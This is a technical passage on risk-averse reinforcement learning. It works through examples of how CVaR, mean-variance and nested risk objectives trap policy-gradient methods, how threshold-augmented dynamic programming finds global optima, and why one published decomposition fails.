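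In problems with many steps, the entropic argument applies to the distribution of whole runs. It requires a policy class that contains mixtures of its members, and the coverage problems of ordinary policy gradients remain. A class restricted to stationary policies, which use the same rule at every step, may not contain such mixtures. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) uses value-based learning to find stationary policies in discounted problems, and proves that a policy derived from the fixed points of its equations is the best stationary one. The exponential also gives rare bad runs a large influence on estimates, so more samples are needed.

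### Random restarts

One could train from several random starting points and keep the best result. If p is uniformly random at the start, each attempt in the CVaR example reaches B with probability 4/9, and five attempts all fail only about 5% of the time. These odds depend on how the agent draws its starting points. A softmax policy with small random scores starts close to p = 0.5. It reaches B only if B's initial score exceeds A's by more than 0.22, and otherwise ends at A.

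The number of attempts needed also grows quickly with the size of the problem. Suppose that n states each contain a copy of this choice and that the agent assesses the risk in each state separately. A random start then avoids every trap with probability (4/9)ⁿ, which is about 1 in 3,300 for 10 states and 1 in 11 million for 20. This is only an illustration, since real traps may overlap or matter less. Each attempt also requires a full training run, and comparing the results means estimating the tail of every final policy's return.

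Strong risk aversion adds flat regions where the gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues, who proved that gradient domination can fail for nested coherent risk, plot a two-armed bandit in which one arm pays −1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and the other always pays −0.5. At α = 0.1, once the agent picks the risky arm with probability above 1/8, the worst tenth of outcomes is all −1, so small changes to the policy leave CVaR unchanged. If the initial probability of picking the risky arm is chosen uniformly at random, it has a 7/8 chance of falling in this flat region, where gradient ascent cannot change the policy.

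### Searching only deterministic policies

If the valleys lie among random policies, one could search only the deterministic ones. When the agent makes one choice, CVaR and mean minus variance are both convex in the choice probabilities. A convex function reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners are the deterministic policies, so one of them is optimal. The result extends to long-run averages, and *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Ma, 2023) gives a short proof for the mean and variance of the reward at each step. The proof replaces the mean inside the variance with a fixed number y, which turns the problem into an ordinary one with changed rewards. Ordinary problems have deterministic optimal policies, and when y is the mean reward of the best policy, the new problem has the same optimal value as the original.

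Under other risk measures, the best strategy may have to be random. In *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016) describe a manager who must pick one of five projects and scores each by its mean minus the expected squared shortfall below the mean. The best single project scores −0.050, while a fair coin toss between two projects that score −0.075 each gives −0.030. The best strategy scores 0.054, and a search limited to deterministic choices would miss it. It picks one of the two worst projects, which score −0.150 each, with probabilities of 63% and 37%. For nested risk, *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012) also notes that a random policy may be strictly better than every deterministic one, but proves that deterministic policies suffice for nested CVaR.

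Even where a deterministic optimum exists, it is hard to find. With 4 actions and 100 states, there are 4¹⁰⁰ (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) deterministic policies that depend only on the state, which is too many to check. There are even more for the CVaR of a whole run, since a policy may also need to take past rewards into account. Improving a policy one action at a time can fail for the same reason as gradient ascent.

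Suppose an agent alternates between two states and can earn either 1 or 3 in each, with no randomness. Its score is the mean reward minus twice the per-step variance, so it scores 1 if it always earns 1 and 3 if it always earns 3. If it starts by always earning 1 and switches to 3 in only one state, the mean rises to 2 but the variance rises to 1, and the score falls to 0. An agent that changes its action in one state at a time therefore keeps earning 1 at every step, although it could safely earn 3. Xia and Ma report that an earlier method based on policy improvement guaranteed only a local optimum for mean-variance problems, and that gradient methods also get stuck in local optima.

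### Adding randomness

The last obvious remedy, which can work, is to keep the policy random for longer, usually with a bonus for the entropy of its action probabilities. In the mean-variance example with λ = 1, the lowest point of the valley is at p = 0.35, and the bonus pushes the policy from A towards p = 0.5, past that point. A bonus weight of 0.66 is enough to remove the local optimum near A, and the final policy still picks B more than 99% of the time.

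In the CVaR example, no weight on the bonus is large enough to move the learner across the valley. The valley's lowest point is at p = 0.556, just past an even split. At p = 0.5 the bonus has zero slope and CVaR falls as the policy moves towards B, so the learner moves towards A. Between 0.5 and 0.556, the bonus also pushes towards A. A learner that starts at p = 0.5 therefore drops below 0.5 and stays there, whatever the weight. It ends at p = 0.12 with a weight of 0.1, and at p = 0.45 with a weight of 1.

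A large problem may contain valleys on both sides of an even split, and a single bonus weight must work for all of them. A weight large enough to move the policy out of one trap also shifts the optimum, as in Mei and colleagues' three-action example. Reducing the weight during training restores the original objective, but by then the policy may have settled on the wrong side of a valley. The extra randomness also does harm while it lasts, because the agent takes random actions in dangerous states as well as safe ones.

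## Why the best action depends on rewards already received

Gradient methods get trapped because they change a policy in small steps. Dynamic programming, the classical way to solve a Markov decision process, does not move in small steps. It starts at the end of the problem, finds the best action for each last decision, records what that action is worth, and uses those values to choose the actions one step earlier. If the problem has no fixed end, value iteration does the same job by applying the Bellman equation

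V(s) = max over a of E[ r + γV(s′) ]

again and again until the values settle. Here r is the reward for the step and s′ is the next state. For the expected return, this finds the global optimum.

When the goal is to maximize expected total reward, the best action does not depend on rewards already received. Expected values add up across stages, and past rewards add the same constant to every option, so the action with the highest expected future reward also gives the highest expected total.

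This argument generally fails for static risk measures. Different runs can reach the same state with different past rewards, and CVaR depends on how each complete run ranks among the others. Past rewards therefore affect how much a later gain or loss matters.

### A coin toss before the choice

In this made-up example, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 10, each with equal probability. Either way, it reaches the same state, where it chooses between a certain reward of 1 and an equal chance of 0 or 3. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent maximises CVaR at α = 0.75, the average of the worst three quarters of outcomes.

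| After 0 | After 10 | Returns | CVaR, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 1 or 11, half each | 4.33 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 0, 3, 10 or 13, a quarter each | 4.33 |
| Gamble | Safe | 0 or 3, a quarter each; 11, half | 4.67 |
| Safe | Gamble | 1, half; 10 or 13, a quarter each | 4.00 |

The best plan is to gamble if the first reward is 0 and play safe if it is 10. A policy that ignores the first reward cannot do this, and randomising doesn't help, since every mixture of "always safe" and "always gamble" also scores 4.33.

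After a payment of 0, the run will be among the worst three quarters whatever the agent does. Every outcome of the second choice therefore counts equally toward CVaR, and the gamble is better because its mean is 1.5, compared with 1 for the sure payment. After a payment of 10, only the worse half of the outcomes that follow counts toward CVaR. The gamble pays 0 in that half, so the sure payment of 1 is better.

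If the agent reconsiders after the coin pays 0, applying the same measure to the second payment alone, it is indifferent at α = 0.75, because the gamble scores (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 3)/0.75 = 1, the same as the sure payment. At α = 0.7, the best plan at the start is still to gamble after 0 and play safe after 10, which scores 4.21, while any policy that ignores the coin scores at most 3.93. But after the coin pays 0, the gamble alone scores only 0.86, so the agent now prefers the sure 1 to the gamble it had planned.

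This is time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best at the start stops being best later under the same criterion, even though the plan already accounted for everything the agent has since learned. An agent working backwards with CVaR at α = 0.7 would choose the safe option in both cases and score 3.86.

One response is to change the objective to nested risk, which applies static risk measures iteratively. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that only risk measures built this way are time-consistent. The other response is to keep the static objective and let the policy depend on past rewards.

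### Adding a threshold to the state

The second approach became practical for CVaR in 2011, when Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, reduced the problem to an ordinary decision process with one extra number in the state. They begin with the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. Since the agent maximises over both policies and thresholds, it can do so in either order:

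best CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/α) × min over policies of E[(η − G)₊] }.

For a fixed η, the inner problem is to minimise an expected shortfall, which dynamic programming can do if the agent keeps track of how much of the threshold remains. If the first reward is r and the later rewards have return G′, then G = r + γG′ and

(η − G)₊ = γ × ( (η − r)/γ − G′ )₊.

The rest of the run is therefore the same problem with a new threshold, (η − r)/γ. Dividing by γ expresses the remaining threshold in the units of the next step. The pair (s, η) is the augmented state, and the remaining threshold is all the agent needs to remember about the past.

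Let v(s, η) be minus the smallest expected shortfall that any policy can achieve from s with threshold η. Converted from costs to rewards, the Bellman operator of Bäuerle and Ott is

(Tv)(s, η) = max over a of γ E[ v(s′, (η − r)/γ) ].

The operator T turns one function into another, and the correct v is a fixed point, meaning that T leaves it unchanged. Under mild conditions, which every finite problem meets, a deterministic policy that depends only on the augmented state achieves the best static CVaR among all policies, including those that use the entire history.

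For the coin example, solving the inner problem at several starting thresholds gives:

| Starting threshold | Best choice after 0 | Best choice after 10 | Score, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Either | 1.00 |
| 3 | Gamble | Either | 2.00 |
| 10 | Gamble | Either | 4.33 |
| 11 | Gamble | Safe | 4.67 |
| 13 | Gamble | Gamble | 4.33 |

With a threshold of 11, an agent that first receives 10 still needs 1. The safe option pays exactly that, while the gamble falls short half the time, so the agent takes the safe option. If the first payment is 0, the agent still needs 11. Neither option can pay that much, so the agent takes the gamble, which has the smaller average shortfall.

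A local search over thresholds can get stuck. In the coin example, the score is the same at every threshold from 12 to 13, so a local search that starts between them has no slope to follow, although 11 is better. Bäuerle and Ott note that the outer problem is generally not convex in their cost setting, and that evaluating a single threshold requires solving a whole decision process. But the score changes by at most (1 + α)/α per unit of threshold, so searching a fine enough grid gets as close to the optimum as desired.

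One example is a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. At α = 0.877, the best plan is to stake everything each time, which ends with either 0 or 160. Over 100,000 simulated runs, the average of the worst 87.7% of outcomes was 36.91. At α = 0.7155, staking everything averages 9.13 over the worst 71.55% of outcomes, while the best plan averages 16.72. At α = 0.025, the best plan is never to bet.

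The augmented state can also help explain time inconsistency. An agent that fixes its threshold rather than α at the start has no reason to change its plan, because the remaining problem has the same form with an updated threshold. In the coin example at α = 0.7, an agent with a threshold of 11 still prefers to gamble after a payment of 0. It is consistent about its target, but the level of risk aversion that this target implies for the remaining rewards changes over time.

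### Why value iteration can return zero

The operator T contains no reward term, so the agent's result enters only through the shortfall at the end of the run. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes the resulting learning signal as sparse. In a problem with no end, the agent never receives this signal.

Muni and colleagues proved that this makes the zero function the only bounded fixed point of T. If v is zero everywhere, then Tv is too, so zero is a fixed point, and value iteration that starts from a table of zeros, a common choice, never leaves it. T is also a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the largest difference between any two functions by at most γ. If there were two different bounded fixed points, applying T would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged, which is impossible.

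This argument does not apply to the correct v, because it is unbounded. When the threshold η is higher than any possible return, the expected shortfall is η minus the expected return, which grows without limit as η rises. Bäuerle and Ott's convergence result holds within a restricted class of functions that have this shape. Starting from −(η)₊, the shortfall before any rewards, gives the right answer in principle. But Muni and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to keep a neural network or a Q-learning table within such a class.

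### Paying the agent at every step

Their remedy is to add (η)₊ to v. The new function measures how much a policy is expected to reduce the initial shortfall, and it always lies within ±r_max/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest size of a single reward. Written with η (their paper tracks −η), the new operator is

(T̄v)(s, η) = max over a of { r̃ + γ E[ v(s′, (η − r)/γ) ] }, where r̃ = (η)₊ − (η − r)₊.

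The redistributed reward r̃ is the part of r that changes the shortfall. If the agent is 11 units short of the threshold and earns 10, all 10 count. If it is 1 unit short and earns 3, only 1 counts. Once it has passed the threshold, further gains don't count, and a loss counts only if it takes the agent back below the threshold. When the discounted values of r̃ are summed over a run, the intermediate terms cancel and leave (η)₊ − (η − G)₊, so the redistribution changes when the agent receives the signal but not the problem it solves.

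In their own illustration, γ = 0.5, the starting threshold is 0 and the rewards are 1, −3, 1 and then 0 forever:

| Step | Reward | Remaining threshold | Reward under the older operator | Redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The return is 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, and the redistributed rewards have the same discounted sum, −0.5 + 0.25. They reflect the loss at step 1 immediately, whereas the older operator would give no feedback at any finite step. Luo and Delage describe a related scheme, return capping, which rewards the agent for each increase in the running total up to a fixed cap.

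Muni and colleagues prove in their main theorem that T̄ is a contraction on all bounded functions and that its only bounded fixed point is the correct one. Value iteration therefore converges to it from any bounded starting guess, including zero. The theorem also shows that thresholds beyond ±r_max/(1 − γ) need no separate treatment. Above that range the agent maximises the mean, and below it every run's return exceeds the threshold.

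### The cost of a grid

The threshold is still a continuous number, so the algorithm rounds it to a grid with spacing Δ. Rounding one way gives a lower bound on the best CVaR and rounding the other way an upper bound. Each is within

γΔ / (α(1 − γ))

of the true optimum, and the policy from the lower bound has a true CVaR at least as high as that bound. The proof assumes that rewards are never positive, which one can arrange by subtracting a constant from every reward.

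A Q-learning version of the algorithm learns action values from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities. An observed reward determines the next threshold for every possible current one, so the algorithm uses each transition to update the values at every threshold on the grid. The values converge with probability one to those of the rounded problem, given standard step sizes and infinitely many visits to every ordinary state-action pair. These visits must include dangerous pairs, so the theorem does not guarantee safety during training.

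The experiments use a robot on a 4 × 5 grid. Each step gives a reward of −1, or −10 in a crater, and the robot moves in the intended direction 75% of the time. With γ = 0.9 and 5,000 grid values spaced about 0.044 apart between −110 and 110, the error bound is about 4 at α = 0.1 and about 40 at α = 0.01. For comparison, every possible return lies between −100 and 0. These are worst-case figures, but they show how the guarantee weakens for strongly risk-averse agents. The table has 400,000 entries, compared with 80 in an ordinary table for the same robot.

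Muni and colleagues ran value iteration and Q-learning with ten random seeds each and tested each policy on 10,000 runs. Q-learning trained for 75,000 episodes. At small α, both methods achieved a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral policy, and the robot entered craters less often as risk aversion rose. The two methods agreed closely except for α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the Q-learning results varied more. In this range, the robot switches from a short route along the bottom to a longer, safer one. In separate runs of value iteration, the upper and lower bounds converged as the grid became finer.

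The guarantee of global optimality covers every policy, even those that remember the whole past. A single run of the algorithm serves every risk level, because α enters only in the final search over thresholds. That search checks every grid value, so it cannot get stuck at a local optimum. The guarantee applies only to finite problems small enough to store in a table, and it is exact only up to the rounding error. The operator also applies to larger problems, but the paper has no proofs or experiments involving neural networks.

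### The decomposition that failed

A competing approach adds the risk level to the state instead of a threshold. Its attraction is that a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, whereas many researchers considered running totals inefficient in practice. It rests on a correct formula by Pflug and Pichler for the CVaR of a fixed policy. If the next state is s with probability p(s), then

CVaR at level α = min over ζ of Σ ζ(s) × (CVaR at level αζ(s)/p(s), given s),

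where the weights ζ(s) sum to 1 and none exceeds p(s)/α. One can picture an adversary who chooses the weights to make bad states more likely. For the best plan in the coin example, the adversary puts weight 2/3 on the payment of 0 and 1/3 on the payment of 10. The risk levels for the second choice become 1 and 0.5, and the formula gives 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 11 = 4.67, as it should.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) turned this formula into a method for choosing policies. At each state and risk level, its operator picks the best action while the adversary picks the weights for the next states. The paper stated that the operator's fixed point was the optimal CVaR, and described the resulting algorithm as the first to compute globally optimal policies for non-trivial problems of this kind. Others used the method for safety analysis, planning under an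 uncertain model and automated driving.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the method can miss the optimum no matter how fine the grid of risk levels is. In their counterexample, α = 0.5 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, it has no choice and receives 10.

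If the agent takes the certain 0, the worst half of outcomes is all zeros and the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is (−10 + 3)/0.5 = −14. The true optimum is therefore 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

The error comes from the order of the choices. A real agent commits to a policy, and the adversary then picks the worst weights for it. If the agent takes the certain 0, the adversary puts all the weight on the first state. The decomposition instead lets the agent choose its action after seeing the weights. With all the weight on the first state, the risk level there becomes 1 and the agent switches to the gamble, which has a mean of 40. The adversary therefore does best with a weight of 0.6 on the first state, which makes the two actions equally good and gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Because the actions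 tie at that weight, the method may choose the gamble, whose true score is −14.

Hau and colleagues suggest that the mistake went unnoticed because the formula works for evaluating a fixed policy. Muni and colleagues report that Godbout and Durand also found, in 2025, that the decomposition fails to recover the optimal policy. A similar decomposition works for optimising value-at-risk, because its weights enter through a maximum and the order of two maximisations does not change the result. The error does not affect methods that track past rewards, including Bäuerle and Ott's.

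### The hardness of mean-variance control

The best action can also depend on past rewards when the goal is to reduce variance. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) describes an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it always chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1 and has no variance. A policy that ignores the first reward cannot remove the variance. Keeping variance small can also lead to strange behaviour, since an agent that receives unexpectedly large rewards early may deliberately seek losses later.

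This problem is still hard when the policy can track past rewards. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether some policy's total reward has a mean of at least one given number and a variance of at most another. This means no algorithm can decide it in polynomial time for every problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

The proof encodes the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, which is known to be hard when the list is long and the numbers are large. With probability 1/2 the run ends at once with a total of 0. Otherwise the agent passes through one state for each number and chooses whether to gain or lose that amount. The variance is zero only if the total is always 0, so the gains must equal the losses. For the list 4, 5, 6, 7, the agent can gain 4 and 7 and lose 5 and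 6.

Useful algorithms are still possible despite this result. If rewards are integers between −K and K and a run has T steps, there are at most 2KT + 1 possible running totals. Mannor and Tsitsiklis approximate the best trade-off between mean and variance by solving a series of linear programs over the augmented states. With K = 100 and T = 50, each state has at most 10,001 totals, which is manageable. With K equal to a billion, it could have 100 billion.

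The problem is even harder for policies that depend only on the current state and the time. It remains NP-hard even when every reward is −1, 0 or 1. For the variance of the total reward, none of the many policy gradient methods that search this class can guarantee a near-optimal policy in polynomial time for every problem unless P = NP. Particular problems may still be easy, and these methods may reach a local optimum quickly. As late as 2025, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* stated that no efficient approach existed for the mean and variance of accumulated rewards over a finite horizon.

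The theorem concerns the variance of a run's total reward. Reward volatility, the per-step measure, does not depend on how rewards combine within a run, so this hardness proof does not apply to it.

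## Measuring risk step by step

Tracking past rewards lets an agent optimise static CVaR. Another way to deal with time inconsistency is to change the objective so that past rewards stop mattering. Nested risk does this by applying a risk measure at every step to the value of what is still to come. Andrzej Ruszczyński worked out its dynamic programming theory for Markov decision processes in 2010. For rewards, the Bellman equation is

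V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ ρ[V(s′)] },

where ρ is a one-step risk measure, such as CVaR at level α, of the random value of the next state. If the reward is random too, ρ acts on r + γV(s′) as a whole. With the mean as ρ, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

### Why the plan stays the same

Ruszczyński and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, define time consistency by comparing two streams of rewards. If streams A and B give the same reward now, and A scores at least as high as B from the next step on, whatever happens in between, then A must score at least as high as B now. Nested risk has this property because ρ is monotone, so raising the value of some next states cannot lower the value of the current one. The best plan from the start therefore contains the best plan from every later state, so the agent can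 work backwards. Conversely, any time-consistent measure that satisfies monotonicity and translation, and gives zero to a stream of zeros, must have the nested form.

Static CVaR fails this test in the earlier coin-toss example, where the best plan at α = 0.7 includes a gamble that the agent would later reject. A nested agent takes the safe option after either result of the coin toss and never has reason to revise its plan, but that plan scores lower on static CVaR.

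Shapiro and Pichler (2016) point out in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* that the principle "don't change the plan later" is vague until one specifies which criterion applies later. The agent in the previous section that fixes its threshold is also consistent, but its criterion depends on its past rewards. Under nested risk, the criterion in a given state is always the same.

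Value iteration converges from any starting guess, as usual. If two value functions differ by at most c in every state, monotonicity and translation ensure that their risks also differ by at most c, so each update shrinks the largest difference by the factor γ. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) notes that, without discounting, dynamic programming doesn't need positive homogeneity.

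### A different objective

Nested risk can be far more pessimistic than static risk. Suppose a run has ten independent steps without discounting, and each step earns −1 if it fails, with probability 0.1, and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes at each step are all failures, so nested CVaR adds −1 at every step as it works backward from the last, for a total of −10. A run earns that return only if all ten steps fail, which happens once in ten billion runs. The static CVaR is −2.85, and the mean is −1.

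The score also depends on when the agent learns the results:

| Results arrive | Failures that nested CVaR counts, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| All ten together | 2.85 |
| In two groups of five | 3.81 |
| In five groups of two | 5.50 |
| One at a time | 10 |

The number of failures has the same distribution in every row. An engineer who gives a simulator a finer time step may therefore change the agent's objective without meaning to.

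At this level, the measure gives a 10% chance of failure the same value as certain failure. The agent would accept a guaranteed loss of 0.9 at every step, or 9 in total, to remove a risk whose average loss is 2.85 in the worst tenth of runs. A milder level helps, but the right level depends on the length of the run. With α = 0.35 per step, nested CVaR gives 2.86 failures over ten steps, close to the static figure. Over 100 steps it gives 28.6, whereas static CVaR at α = 0.1 gives about 15.5. Good and bad luck partly cancel over a long run, but the nested calculation doesn't account for this because it adds the same penalty at every step.

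The extra caution can be worth accepting because a nested agent is equally careful in a given state however well the run has gone, whereas a static agent has no reason to be careful once its rewards put it safely above its threshold. The nested agent also needs no record of past rewards, so a single table over the ordinary states is enough. The static objective suits a pension fund, where the total is what matters because a good year can make up for a bad one. The nested objective is better when every step treats a different patient, because earlier successes are a poor reason for taking risks with the next one.

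Nested risk can be less pessimistic than static risk, although Huang and colleagues describe it as a pessimistic bound. Their description is true of the ten steps but not in general. Suppose a fair coin leads either to a certain loss of 5 or to a gamble that loses 10 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.5, both branches have a score of −5, so the nested score is −5. The worst half of all outcomes contains losses of 10 with probability 0.125 and losses of 5 with probability 0.375, so the static score is −6.25.

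### An adversary with a new budget at every step

Because a coherent measure is a worst case over reweighted probabilities, the Bellman equation can also take the form

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × min over q of Σ q(s′)V(s′) }.

Here an adversary picks the transition probabilities q from a permitted set. For CVaR, q(s′) can be at most 1/α times the true probability. This is the Bellman equation of a robust Markov decision process in which the adversary chooses separately for every state and action (rectangularity). Risk aversion and robustness to model error therefore lead to the same computation here, although α determines the permitted set in the first case and uncertainty about the model determines it in the second.

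The adversary also explains the gap between 10 and 2.85. In the nested problem, it can multiply the probability of failure by 10 at every step, which makes each failure certain. In the static problem, it can multiply the probability of each complete run by at most 10, so ten failures in a row still have a probability of only one in a billion.

### Where policy gradients fail

Value iteration finds the best nested policy in a small problem. Huang and colleagues proved that policy gradients have no such general guarantee. They apply the risk measure to the mixture of next states that results when the agent draws an action at random, so it covers the randomness of both the policy and the environment.

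Their earlier example of a two-armed bandit shows the effect. At α = 0.1, the score is flat once the agent picks the risky arm more than 1/8 of the time. Neither of the usual risk-neutral explanations applies. The policy class contains every policy, so it is closed under policy improvement, and the agent chooses in only one state, so coverage isn't the problem.

In place of gradient domination, they proved that

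gap to the optimum ≤ ratio × (largest gain predicted by the gradient + ε_L + ε_U).

The ratio compares the states that the best and current policies visit under the adversary's transition probabilities instead of the true ones. ε_L depends on how far the current policy's threshold is from the best policy's, and for CVaR its size is proportional to 1/α. ε_U comes from limits on the adversary that depend on the policy, and is zero for CVaR. Both terms are zero for the mean, which recovers the result of Agarwal and colleagues. With a smooth objective, the best of T policies has a gap of order 1/√T plus these two terms, which more training may not remove. CVaR is not smooth in general, so even this rate needs extra assumptions.

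The bound cannot be improved in general, because its two sides are equal in the following example. One action always fails, the other fails 10% of the time, a failure earns −1, and α = 0.5. If the agent picks the worse action with probability 4/9, exactly half of all outcomes are failures. Ignoring discounting, the score is −1, the optimum is −0.2, and ε_L accounts for the whole gap of 0.8. The example is slightly artificial, because the objective has a kink at 4/9 and a small move towards the better action would help. At any higher probability of the worse action, however, the objective is flat and the gap is still 0.8.

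Even estimating the gradient is difficult, because it is an average over runs in the adversary's version of the problem, while the agent's experience comes from the real one. The simplest correction weights each run by a product of factors, one per step, each as large as 1/α. With α = 0.25, the weight of a 20-step run can reach 4²⁰, or about a trillion. Huang and colleagues instead estimate how much more often the agent visits each state in the adversary's version than in the real one.

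They tested both methods on Cliffwalk, a 4 × 12 grid where the penalty is 1 for each move and 100 for falling off a cliff. The simple correction diverged on this grid and worked only on a 2 × 4 one. With the better method and α = 1, the agent learned the shortest path, which runs along the cliff edge, but it often failed to reach the goal on a version with slippery cells above the cliff. With α = 0.25, it took a longer, safer path on both versions, although the shortest path is optimal at every α when no cells are slippery. This is probably because the policy is still random during training, which makes walking along the edge risky even without slippery cells.

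### Expected conditional risk

Yu and Ying (2023), in *On the Global Convergence of Risk-Averse Policy Gradient Methods*, obtained a global guarantee for a different step-by-step measure, the expected conditional risk measure. It assesses the risk of each single reward from the state just before it, and then averages over the ways in which the run could have reached that state:

r₁ + γρ(r₂ | s₁) + γ²E[ρ(r₃ | s₂)] + γ³E[ρ(r₄ | s₃)] + …

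Here ρ is (1 − λ) times the mean plus λ times CVaR. In the ten-step example, the measured risk is still ten failures at λ = 1, but it falls to 5.5 at λ = 0.5.

The measure can miss risks with delayed consequences. Suppose a robot has a 10% chance of entering a blocked corridor. If it loses 10 on entry, the measure with α = 0.1, λ = 1 and no discounting gives −10. If entry costs nothing but the loss follows with certainty one step later, the measure gives only −1, the mean, because the loss is certain once the robot is in the corridor and the measure averages over whether it gets there. Nested CVaR gives −10 in both cases.

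The advantage is that the problem becomes an ordinary one with a larger state. By the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, CVaR is a maximum over thresholds, so the agent can choose the threshold as part of its action. At step t it picks an action and a threshold η_{t+1} for the next reward, and then carries the threshold into the next state. Converted from costs, the new reward is r₁ + γλη₂ at the first step and

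(1 − λ)r_t − (λ/α)(η_t − r_t)₊ + γλη_{t+1}

after that. A higher threshold earns more immediately, but the agent pays for any shortfall at the next step. Unlike Bäuerle and Ott's threshold, which tracks the whole run, this one lasts for a single step.

Yu and Ying proved gradient domination for finite problems with thresholds on a grid. The constant in the gradient domination inequality is finite only if the first step gives every pair of action and threshold a positive probability and every possible second state is reachable. The bound on the number of iterations grows without limit as the smallest of these probabilities approaches zero. For softmax policies, they added a penalty that keeps the probabilities positive.

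*On the Global Convergence of Risk-Averse Natural Policy Gradient Methods* (2023, revised 2025) adds an entropy bonus and uses the natural gradient. With a suitable step size and exact values, the error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. At the largest permitted step size this factor is γ, so for γ = 0.98 the error halves about every 34 iterations. The method converges to the optimum with the bonus included, and a small enough bonus brings this as close to the original optimum as desired.

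The work per iteration grows with the size of the problem, although the number of iterations hardly depends on it. The policy table has an entry for every combination of state, old threshold, action and new threshold, so a grid of 1,000 thresholds multiplies its size by a million. At the same step size and γ = 0.98, an error of δ in the estimated values can leave the action values wrong by up to about 4,900δ. The paper's sample bound grows like 1/(1 − γ)⁸, which is about 4 × 10¹³ before accounting for the size of the problem and the desired accuracy. The bound also assumes a simulator that can start from any state. These are upper bounds, so practical needs may be much smaller.

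The 2023 experiments used a 4 × 4 Cliffwalk with γ = 0.98 and α = 0.05. A move costs 1, a fall costs 5 and returns the agent to the start, and each of the two cells above the cliff causes a fall 10% of the time. The shortest path costs 5 without a fall, and the safe one always costs 7. Since a step can only cost 1 or 5, two thresholds are enough. Yu and Ying trained for 10,000 episodes in each of ten runs, and describe the final routes from one of them:

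| Weight on CVaR, λ | Route near the end of training |
|---|---|
| 0 | Shortest path |
| 0.25 | Through one slippery cell, then up to the safe path |
| 0.5, 0.75 and 1 | Safe path |

On a 5 × 5 grid, the natural gradient with an entropy bonus reached a low cost after about 200 episodes, while the plain gradient took 500. Without the bonus, the natural gradient improved for 100 episodes and then got worse, which Yu and Ying attribute to numerical problems in inverting a matrix. This test used neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. The experiments show that the methods can learn cautious behaviour, but all these grids are small enough to solve with dynamic programming, so the results provide little evidence about traps in large problems.

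### Why the two results do not conflict

The measures differ, but the more important difference is how the two objectives treat a random policy. Huang and colleagues let the policy mix the outcomes and then measure the risk of the mixture. In Yu and Ying's enlarged problem, the agent draws an action and a threshold together, and the objective is a plain expected value over that draw. Each action can therefore have its own threshold. For the two-armed bandit at α = 0.1, this gives:

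| Probability of the risky arm | Risk of the mixture | Average of the arms' separate risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.05 | −0.70 | −0.525 |
| 0.125 | −1 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column is a straight line, so it has a slope everywhere, and gradient ascent reaches the safe arm.

In this bandit, the reward comes with the next state. If an action determines its own reward directly, the agent chooses the threshold one step earlier, before drawing the action, so it again has to use the same threshold for every action. But the threshold is now part of the state, so the policy can learn a separate response to each threshold. To learn these responses, the agent must keep trying all the thresholds during training, which is part of the condition on the first step in Yu and Ying's theorem.

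Nesting itself is therefore not what creates the traps. Suppose that one keeps nested risk but measures the risk of each action separately and averages over the policy:

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) { r(s, a) + γ ρ[V(s′)] }.

Gradient domination then follows from comparing the original problem with an ordinary decision process, in which the transition probabilities are fixed at those the adversary chooses against the current policy. The current policy scores the same in both. The best policy scores at least as high in the ordinary process, because the adversary can no longer respond to it. The gap between the current policy and the best one is therefore at least as large there as in the original problem, and the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues bounds it without extra terms. If the adversary's choice is unique, the gradient is the same in both problems. Coverage still matters, but now for the states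 that the adversary steers towards.

For nested CVaR, this change of objective does not change the best policy, because some deterministic policy is optimal and the two objectives agree on deterministic policies. For other measures, the best policy may change. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* shows that a random policy can be strictly better than deterministic ones, while Cheng and Jaimungal (2022) give a sufficient condition for deterministic actions to be optimal. The averaged score also makes random policies look safer than they are. A policy that picks the risky arm 5% of the time scores −0.525, but its CVaR is −0.70. This is a reason to take the most probable action in each state once training ends, as Yu and Ying did in their Cliffwalk tests.

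### Estimating nested risk from samples

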